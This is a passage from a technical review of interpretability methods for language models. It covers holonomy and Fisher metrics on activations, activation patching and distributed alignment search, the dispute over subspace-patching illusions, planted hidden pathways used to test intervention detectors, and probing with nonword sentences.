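The remedy does not transfer directly to language models. A decoder estimates an unknown data surface, so its error away from the data has to be accounted for. A trained language model is itself the function under study, so its Jacobian is exact up to rounding, even at an unnatural activation. But researchers could mistake that Jacobian for something the model learned from data, when it may only reflect how this kind of network extrapolates.

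### Early measurements of holonomy

In *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) measured holonomy in image classifiers by drawing small circles in pixel space around test images and estimating, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the hidden representation turned around each circle. They used PCA on neighbouring images to choose the planes in which the circles lay, but warn that these planes may not match meaningful changes to the image. To reduce off-manifold artefacts, they suggest using small rotations or shifts of the image instead.

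A more basic problem is that the paper's holonomy values may be only rounding error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the values for one layer under four training methods were between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. In a separate test on handwritten digits, a loop of radius zero, which cannot have any holonomy, gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. The paper's formula could explain this. At each step it aligns two clouds of neighbouring points, but both clouds are the same set of points, so the best rotation is always no rotation. If the code follows the formula, any value above zero is rounding error. Choosing separate neighbours for the two clouds raised the value by 0.22, hundreds of thousands of times the original measurement.

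*A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) restricts holonomy to small loops around a single state of a language model. Carrying a vector from one state to the next would require a path through many states that the model never produced. Small loops avoid such a long path, but they can still enclose unnatural points, as the comparison of A and B shows.

### Holonomy in Gemma's SAE planes

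The most detailed test in a language model is *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026), a preregistered study of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Richards tested whether holonomy is larger in planes built from meaningful directions. If it were, holonomy could help map where a model's activations carry the most meaning.

#### Base points and planes

Richards took 390 passages from Wikipedia articles, cut each to 64 tokens and used the last token's residual stream activation after layer 12 as a natural base point. The study measured the curvature of the next layer alone, with the rest of the passage held fixed.

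Each base point got three kinds of plane:

- An active plane contains the directions of two SAE latents that are active at the base point. Richards chose the pair with the strongest joint activation that the layer did not make nearly parallel.
- A mixed plane pairs one active latent with a randomly chosen inactive one.
- A random plane contains two random directions.

The active planes had the largest in-plane magnitude, the length of the part of the activation that lies in the plane, measured with the pullback metric. If holonomy depended on this magnitude, a difference in holonomy between planes could be unrelated to meaning. Richards therefore rescaled the in-plane part of each activation to two fixed lengths, 32.28 and 45.00, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Richards then drew the loop around the rescaled point, with a radius of 0.6% of the original activation's length.

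This matching centred the loops on constructed points instead of the natural base points. In the active planes, the median distance from the base point to the loop's centre was 10.6 loop radii, or about 6% of the activation's length. In the mixed planes, the median was 13.9 radii, or about 8%, and 5% of the centres were more than 31% of the activation's length from the base point.

#### From loop to holonomy

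At each point of the loop, the layer's Jacobian turns the plane's two directions into two output vectors, which span a tangent plane. The method carries a pair of arrows from each tangent plane to the next by projection. After a full circuit, a 2 × 2 matrix T describes how the arrows have changed. Holonomy is the turn divided by the enclosed area:

$$\theta=\tfrac12(T_{21}-T_{12}),\qquad H=\frac{|\theta|}{\rho^2\sqrt{\det M}}$$

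Here ρ is the radius and M is the pullback metric within the plane. In a check at four base points, the turn was almost exactly proportional to the square of the radius, as it should be for a small loop on a smooth surface.

#### What reversed

Richards predicted that active planes would have more holonomy than mixed planes, and set a 25% increase as the smallest difference that would count. Active planes instead had about a quarter less (a log difference of −0.294, or a ratio of 0.745).

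| Comparison | Log difference | 95% interval | Change in holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active against mixed, both magnitudes | −0.294 | −0.440 to −0.149 | −26% |
| Active against mixed, low magnitude | −0.241 | −0.395 to −0.088 | −21% |
| Active against mixed, high magnitude | −0.348 | −0.513 to −0.183 | −29% |
| High against low magnitude | −0.094 | −0.227 to 0.039 | −9% |
| Random against mixed, low magnitude | 0.190 | 0.040 to 0.340 | +21% |
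| Random against mixed, high magnitude | −0.036 | −0.185 to 0.114 | −3% |

Greater in-plane magnitude did not raise holonomy, so magnitude alone is a poor explanation for the reversal. The random planes had much smaller natural magnitudes than the mixed and active planes. Matching their magnitudes would have required extrapolation, so Richards did not judge whether the predicted order of random, mixed and active held. The last two rows of the table are descriptive only.

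#### Two measures of distance from natural data

One explanation for the reversal is that active planes stay closer to the activation manifold and that the layer is less curved there. Richards examined this with two measures. The SAE's reconstruction distance measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the points on the loop, and the nearest-neighbour distance measures how far those points are from recorded activations. Reconstruction distance can be small even for unnatural points if they are built from the SAE's own directions, and the loops in the active and mixed planes follow those directions.

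Richards adjusted the main result for reconstruction distance and for the angle between the plane's directions. He used nearest-neighbour distance only as a diagnostic, in place of the planned Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance needs an invertible covariance matrix, but with 390 activations in 2,304 dimensions, the matrix has a rank of at most 389 and can't be inverted.

The adjusted and unadjusted estimates were both −0.29439. They had to match because Richards centred the covariates by subtracting their averages, and the intercept of a least-squares fit with centred covariates always equals the average of the outcome. So the match is not evidence that the two covariates fail to explain the reversal, although Richards treats it as such while warning that other confounds remain. A later check with nearest-neighbour distance also left the estimate at −0.29439, for the same reason.

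The fitted relationships are more informative. Differences in reconstruction distance explained about 0.1% of the variation in the holonomy gap between base points, and differences in nearest-neighbour distance explained about 0.9%. Distance could still affect the average gap. If every mixed plane were farther from the manifold than the active planes by about the same amount, that constant difference could produce a gap without explaining any of its variation. A better estimate would be the gap the model predicts when active and mixed planes are equally far from the manifold.

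A rough estimate from the published figures is that the distance between base points and loop centres would account for about 0.024 of the 0.294 gap. The fitted slope is about 0.007 per loop radius, and the median distances differ by 3.3 radii. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship and uses medians in place of averages.

#### Stretch and shear

A more serious concern is that the transport matrix T, which ideally would describe only a rotation, also contained stretch and shear. T's total departure from the identity matrix explained 40% of the variation in the holonomy gap, but some of that relationship is probably automatic because the total appears to include the rotation itself. Stretch and shear alone explained 14%, but the robust interval for that effect included zero.

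The formula for θ also distorts the angle unless the plane's two directions are perpendicular and equally long after passing through the layer. Suppose the layer keeps them perpendicular but stretches the first twice as much as the second. A true turn by a small angle φ then gives T₂₁ = 2φ and T₁₂ = −φ/2, so the formula returns 1.25φ. The unequal magnitudes of these entries also look like shear, although the arrows have only rotated.

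If the layer stretched mixed planes unevenly by a ratio of 2.24 and active planes evenly, this error alone would produce a 26% gap. The published results do not show whether the plane types differed in this way. Measuring the angle with two directions that are perpendicular and equally long under M would remove the error.

#### What Richards concludes

Richards describes the result as a reversal in one specific measurement, with an unknown cause, and does not claim that meaning reduces curvature. The active planes differ from the mixed ones in how many latents are active and how strongly. They may also lie closer to the activation manifold, which Richards says is the possibility the study measured least well. The proposed next experiment would match the planes on activation strength, number of active latents, displacement and shear.

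The result counts against the original prediction for this model, layer and method. It is much weaker evidence about the geometry of natural activations, because the loops circled constructed points and the mixed planes included directions that the SAE did not use at the base point.

### Computing the metric at natural inputs

The safest pullback metric uses natural points and only the directions in which the data vary. Brandon and colleagues could compute one because they built the data manifold themselves, a torus whose points are pairs of angles. They differentiated the hidden activations with respect to the two angles. In networks trained on XOR, the hidden layer stretched the torus near the boundaries of each input category and compressed it elsewhere, while the output layer's metric reflected the combined XOR rule. For the functions A and B, the same approach would give a stretch of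 1 everywhere on the data line, correctly showing no difference between them. But for a language model's activations, the natural directions are mostly unknown.

#### Natural points, all directions

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the Fisher metric at activations from ordinary web text, using all 768 directions in GPT-2 small. If every direction had the same effect on the output, the metric would be a multiple of the identity matrix. It differed from the nearest such multiple by more than 97% of its own size at every layer tested. Part of that difference does not require learned structure, because JᵀJ would differ by about 71% if J were a square Jacobian of random Gaussian numbers. But 97% is far higher, and the metric's effective rank, a measure of how many directions matter, was only 2% to 17% of the full dimension.

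These figures describe the model's response at natural points, but they mix directions along the manifold with directions off it, so they cannot show that the few influential directions are the ones in which natural activations vary.

Wang and colleagues also used the metric to steer models between verb forms such as "run" and "runs" with as little effect as possible on other tokens. In GPT-2 small, they recomputed the metric after each step, at activations already changed by steering. When they replaced the metric with the identity matrix, the unwanted KL divergence was typically 1.3 times as high. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.8 and 2.5 times as high at early and middle layers, but the metric's advantage was not significant at the deepest layers tested. This result does not depend on whether the steered activations are natural.

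#### Between two natural inputs

Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested directly whether natural points are enough. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. For each pair of versions, they used the Fisher metric on the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) to predict how much the next-token probabilities would differ. The table gives average rank correlations with the actual difference:

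| Distance used | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the Fisher metric at both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher metric added up along the straight path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The best predictions depended on points between the two prompts, where the embedding doesn't match any actual token. Near the middle of the path, the Fisher length of the same small step was typically about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen3 and about 4 times in GPT-2. Cavanagh and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity at off-manifold points.

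The path works so well because, for any smooth function, the total change between two points is exactly the sum of the small changes along a path between them, whether or not the path is natural. The plateau experiments also suggest why the middle matters most. If the output barely changes near either end, most of the change has to happen in between. The large values in the middle are therefore needed to predict the difference between two prompts, but they would be misleading estimates of how sensitive the model is at an ordinary prompt.

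#### Curvature from recorded activations

Geometry can also be estimated without differentiating the network. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates intrinsic dimension and curvature from natural activations in all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and uses these estimates to predict how much SAE reconstructions improve as the dictionary grows. It defines the Fisher pullback metric but does not compute it. The estimates use no constructed points, but the dimension estimator relies on distances between neighbours and so has the weaknesses that Schulte and Rügamer identified.

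Like Richards, Zaher and colleagues report curvature in Gemma 2 2B, but they measure how far the set of activations departs from its tangent planes, while Richards measures the Gaussian curvature that one layer gives to a chosen plane. A rolled sheet of paper is curved by the first measure but not by the second.

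## Interventions that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism

Researchers often test a hypothesis about a network by changing an activation and checking whether the network's answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the changed activation lies outside the natural distribution, the network may produce the predicted answer through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary inputs. The experiment then appears to confirm a hypothesis that may be false.

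### A circuit with a silent unit

Grant and colleagues constructed a circuit small enough to check by hand. It feeds an activation with four coordinates into three ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
$$u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The circuit adds the three outputs and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. A mean-difference patch from B to A therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

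| Activation | Coordinates | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

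The patch makes the circuit classify both class B activations as class A. In case 1, the total comes entirely from u₃, which is inactive for all four natural activations. The circuit never uses u₃ to recognise class A, so a researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the patch had supplied what the circuit normally uses.

In case 2, the decision passes through u₁, which also detects natural class A activations. The three outputs are identical to those for the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0), so no measurement after the units could reveal the patch. But the input to u₁ is unusual, because the patched values of the first two coordinates only just cancel the unit's threshold of 0.5. The decisive 0.25 comes from the fourth coordinate, which is zero in every natural class A activation. It is therefore safe to claim here which unit produced the decision, but not which coordinates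 drove that unit.

Both patched activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so nearest-neighbour distance cannot tell which of them switched on the silent unit.

Grant and colleagues also move the patched activations to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. Both patched activations land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is zero, which they take as confirmation that the patch worked only because it left the natural distribution. But the weighted averages all have the form (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), and the total is positive for every t from 0 to 1 except exactly 0.5. A patch that landed slightly to either side would have passed the same check, so the silent unit is much better evidence than the projection.

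### Harmless, harmful and dormant divergence

Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or subcircuit a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural data but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention. Divergence that switches on such a pathway is potentially harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms. Divergence is harmless to many claims if it has no effect downstream. If ψ is the rest of the network and X is a set of natural activations, the harmless changes are

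$$\mathcal N(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for every } x\in X\}$$

A change can also be harmless without belonging to this set. Suppose a network uses one coordinate only through its sign, and that coordinate normally rises and falls with another. Changing the first coordinate from 3 to 1 may create a pair of values that never occur together, but the output stays the same.

Again, whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. In the ReLU circuit, u₃ undermines the claim that natural class A inputs produce the decision in the same way, but it does not affect the claim that adding this vector changes the decision.

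A dormant behavioural change has no effect in the contexts a researcher tests but alters the output in others. Grant and colleagues illustrate this by adding a third class, C, and a number c that the context supplies. The scores become

$$y_A=u_1+u_2+0.5u_3,\qquad y_B=0.25,\qquad y_C=u_3+c-1$$

For the patched case 1 activation, A and B tie at 0.25, and the circuit breaks ties in favour of A. The score for C is c − 0.5, so the answer switches to C once c exceeds 0.75. On natural inputs u₃ is zero, and C cannot be the answer unless c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts with c below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

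Grant and colleagues suggest a practical check, Algorithm 1. It takes the part of the altered activation that lies off a locally fitted surface, adds it to other natural activations and tests whether the output changes. The check can miss dormant changes, because nobody can test every context.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation that stores a particular variable. A researcher begins with a hypothesis, for example that a model records which of two names came first in a sentence. For any pair of inputs, the hypothesis predicts what the model would answer on one input if this variable took its value from the other. In the simplest version, the search learns one direction v of length 1 and swaps the activations' components along it:

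$$\hat h=h_{\text{trg}}+\left(v\cdot h_{\text{src}}-v\cdot h_{\text{trg}}\right)v$$

Gradient descent adjusts v to make the predicted answers more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. Neither the training objective nor the score measures how the model arrives at that answer.

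### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how searching for a subspace to patch can go wrong. Their example combines two directions. Along the first, called disconnected, the activations of the two inputs differ, but this has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, could change the output, but activations barely vary along it on natural data. Patching along either direction alone does almost nothing. Patching along their sum changes the output because the difference along the disconnected direction pushes the activation along the dormant one.

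Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so the output normally depends only on the third. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if the researcher had patched the third unit, but that unit is still 1.

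#### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the names' positions to heads in layers 9 to 11, and that the MLP block of layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

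They used DAS to find a direction for name position in that MLP block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP block has 3,072 hidden units but writes into a space of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. The table shows how far each patch shifted the model from the right name towards the wrong one. At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers either name.

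| Patched part | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If a direction represents what the model uses, removing its disconnected part should make no difference. Removing that part barely changes the effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of it in the MLP block. The learned residual direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, which is independent evidence that the model uses the residual direction.

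Makelov and colleagues obtained an even stronger effect from a direction in the MLP block after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. This is their best evidence, because training cannot have stored name position in random weights. They expect such directions in most MLP blocks that sit between two communicating parts of a network, and recommend searching the residual stream instead.

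Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed single facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Most of that effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They connect this to a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact with a small edit to one MLP weight matrix. The method works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Over many middle layers, the edits behaved much like patches that use a dormant pathway, which would explain why a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored.

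#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Natural activations generally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so they see no reason why a faithful direction should exclude those directions. They would regard well-supported cases as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

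Wu and colleagues also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test rejects directions that are plainly correct. In the copying network, patching along the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the disconnected part of that direction, the output rises only to 1.8.

That figure comes from using the shortened direction without rescaling it. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives 5 again, so the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The copying network is still a poor test of the method because its output depends on only one direction. Removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction and rescaling leaves that one direction, so the misleading direction passes too. In GPT-2, the remaining space has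 768 dimensions, and the test can distinguish between directions.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. They regard that as a failure to find anything, and note that their own work on a larger model routinely gave much higher accuracy, around 85% in one study. A large percentage shift can also mean very little. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. In the experiments on facts, the search was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on any others, so it only had to find some way of producing one answer.

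Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. Several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the model halfway toward a different answer matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They also tested the name directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting probably doesn't explain that result.

The two groups agree on more than their argument suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, and they too concluded that the block carries hardly any information about name position. Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, also co-wrote the later published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* adds that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. The two groups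 still disagree about how often a well-trained search with a high score would give a misleading result, and GPT-2's MLP block cannot settle that because the search scored low there.

#### When part of an activation does more than the whole

The MLP result has another possible explanation. The block might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output

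$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4$$

in which h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural data. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second to the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is also −1. The patch reproduces the second activation's output, although the difference normally comes entirely from h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks, and Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that it would occur in every MLP block where they expect a misleading direction.

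*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that both explanations have the same mathematics. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and w the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, while patching along a direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). The effects of perpendicular directions that together span the activation add up to the whole effect. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest have a combined effect of the opposite sign. Patching the learned MLP direction shifted GPT-2's output by 46.7%, and patching the whole block shifted it by −8%, so under this approximation the rest of the block contributed about −55%.

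The largest effect that any single direction can have is

$$\tfrac12\left(\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|+w\cdot\Delta\right)$$

If the output depends linearly on an activation through a weight vector w, and patching changes that activation by Δ, then patching the whole activation has no effect on the output when w and Δ are perpendicular. Patching only along the direction halfway between them still changes the output by half of ‖w‖‖Δ‖. This direction combines a disconnected and a dormant direction, as Makelov and colleagues described. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees between w and Δ at the last state before the output. At that angle, patching along the best direction changes the output about 3.3 times as much as patching the whole activation.

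DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the model is certain of the target answer, so the loss keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the answer has changed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a set of movie reviews, the learned direction had 3 times the effect of replacing the whole activation. Training DAS to match the effect of the full replacement removed most of the excess, both at that layer and at earlier ones.

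A direction is not necessarily misleading just because it has a larger effect than the whole activation. The residual direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation, and the other evidence for it is good. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not claim to settle whether the excess is an illusion. Their comparison shows how much of the learned effect the network produces when it receives the entire natural activation.

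### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions. The main tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after one such as "The keys near the cabinet".

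Each added unit monitors one direction in a later layer. It switches on only if the activation goes further along that direction than it did on any of the study's prompts, plus a small margin. The additions therefore leave the model's answers on those prompts unchanged. Once a unit is on, it pushes the model towards one of the answers. Liu and Chen used four designs:

- Silent pathways add new units that write directly to the output.
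- Hijacked pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

The interventions included full patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen reran each one with the added pathways switched off. They counted a result as a wrong-mechanism success if the intervention produced the intended answer with those pathways on but not with them off.

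#### Why nearby points can mislead

Among successful interventions, distance from natural data poorly predicted which ones had used a planted pathway. On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances had AUROCs (0.5 is chance) of 0.21 to 0.46 across the four models, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Mahalanobis distance and Grant and colleagues' Algorithm 1 did better in some settings but were inconsistent. Algorithm 1's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

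An AUROC below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural data than the others. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a small step can activate a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

Suppose that natural activations of two classes lie at x = 0 and x = 10, with y always between −0.4 and 0.4, and that the network changes its answer at x = 5. An intervention that moves a point from x = 0 to x = 6 succeeds through the normal mechanism but ends 4 away from the nearest class. If a hidden unit switches on at y = 0.5 and strongly affects the answer, moving the same point to y = 0.6 also succeeds and ends at most 0.6 away. Choosing the successful intervention nearest to natural data would therefore select the second, which works through the wrong mechanism.

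The distances did better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked which decisions depended mainly on a planted pathway, with nearest-neighbour AUROCs ranging from 0.53 to 0.84. Distance can therefore help identify risky interventions in general, but it is much less useful for checking a result that already looks right.

#### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

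$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(L)\,(L-L_{\text{clamped}})\right)}{\mathrm{median}\,|L_{\text{natural}}|}$$

Here L is the difference between the two answers' logits. If a typical natural difference is 4, and clamping reduces the difference under an intervention from 3 to −1, HPC is 1. A change that has no effect on later layers gives an HPC of zero, however far it moves the activation.

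HPC identified wrong-mechanism successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijacked and distributed pathways. Liu and Chen treat these results as an upper bound because all three designs push individual neurons outside their ranges, which is what the test detects. In the silent design, clamping the new units is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

In-range pathways are the harder test. A second version of HPC first moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to 30 nearby natural ones, so it can detect some unusual combinations. The table gives AUROCs for successful interventions with in-range pathways:

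| Model and task | Local-PCA distance | HPC, ranges only | HPC with local surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
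| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The local surface helps in most cases, but no detector worked reliably for Qwen on the gender task. Small differences in the table mean little, because when Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21.

#### Searches that find the shortcut

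Training a search for the subspace to intervene on makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

In GPT-2, DAS succeeded on 87% to 91% of the gender examples, but at least 90% of those successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. A high score, which Wu and colleagues argue is good evidence, therefore doesn't rule out a wrong mechanism if the model contains an easy shortcut. It is not yet known how often ordinary training creates such shortcuts. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural later activity to the search's training objective reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways to under 5%.

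### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the original models and counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. In every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS interventions were suspicious.

They then restricted DAS so that it could not use the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the main PCA axes of the activations. If those contain the model's real signal, any success has to come from other directions. The table shows the results when the search excluded one PCA axis. "Names" is the task from the GPT-2 dispute.

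| Model and task | Success rate | Successes | HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, names | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 2.8% | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 6.0% | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, names | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

None of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B was suspicious. The search often succeeded in that model, probably because the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect. Restricted searches in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B produced no suspicious successes either.

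In Qwen, 32% of the successes on the agreement task were suspicious, or 30% when the search excluded four axes. The restricted search rarely succeeded, so these cases were only about 2% of its attempts. They all occurred at the final token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS had 2 suspicious successes out of 808. They involved neurons that are active on natural data but that the intervention pushed beyond their usual range, which doesn't fit the original picture of a silent unit switching on. Their local-PCA distances were 2.5 to 7 times those of full patches at the same token and layer, so checking distance would have given some warning.

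Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody planted the pathways and there is no independent label. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which can make a decision look more dependent on unusual activity than it was.

The low rates elsewhere don't rule out wrong-mechanism successes, because HPC can miss them. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of these successes when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that when a learned direction changed the output at a site where patching the whole activation did not, the effect ran largely through attention. HPC could miss such an intervention if the later MLP neurons stayed within their normal ranges.

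## Unnatural text as a test input

Researchers can also change the input text instead of editing the activations. The network then computes every activation itself, but unnatural text can still lead to activations that ordinary text never produces. Although the tokenizer splits unknown words into tokens from its vocabulary, the sequence of tokens may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Separating meaning from grammar

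In ordinary language, meaning and grammar usually point to the same answer. A probe that has to find the subject of "chased" in "Two dogs chased a red ball" could use the word order, or it could use the fact that dogs chase things and balls don't. Unnatural text removes one of these clues at a time:

| Text | Example | Word meanings | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Two dogs chased a red ball | Kept | Kept |
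| Word list | ball dogs red chased | Kept | Removed |
| Jabberwocky sentence | Two blons frasked a wep tam | Removed | Kept |
| Nonword list | tam blons wep frasked | Removed | Removed |

Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, keep function words such as "all" and "but", which are enough for some kinds of reasoning. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) points out that English speakers hear a contradiction in "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug". A word list keeps the meanings of individual words but, as *From Language to Language-ish* (2020) notes, loses the meaning they form together.

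Typos change a text's spelling but are supposed to leave its meaning intact. Templated prompts put the same wording around many items, so only the item varies.

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, checked earlier claims that language models encode grammar by using jabberwocky, sentences in which nonwords replace many of the content words. They trained probes on ordinary sentences to recover which words are grammatically linked, then tested them on jabberwocky. Averaged over BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the share of links one probe found was 15.4 percentage points lower on jabberwocky than on ordinary sentences. With BERT's activations, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only single-word vectors and positions.

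The probes had therefore relied partly on meaning. Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack grammar, because the problem could be that the probes were trained only on ordinary text. Training new probes on jabberwocky would have helped to settle this, but Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough nonwords.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided nonwords by replacing content words with real words that occur in the same grammatical positions. Probes kept most of their accuracy on the resulting nonsense sentences. Native speakers judged only 73% to 87% of these sentences grammatical, depending on the language, so broken grammar may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

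### Agreement between models

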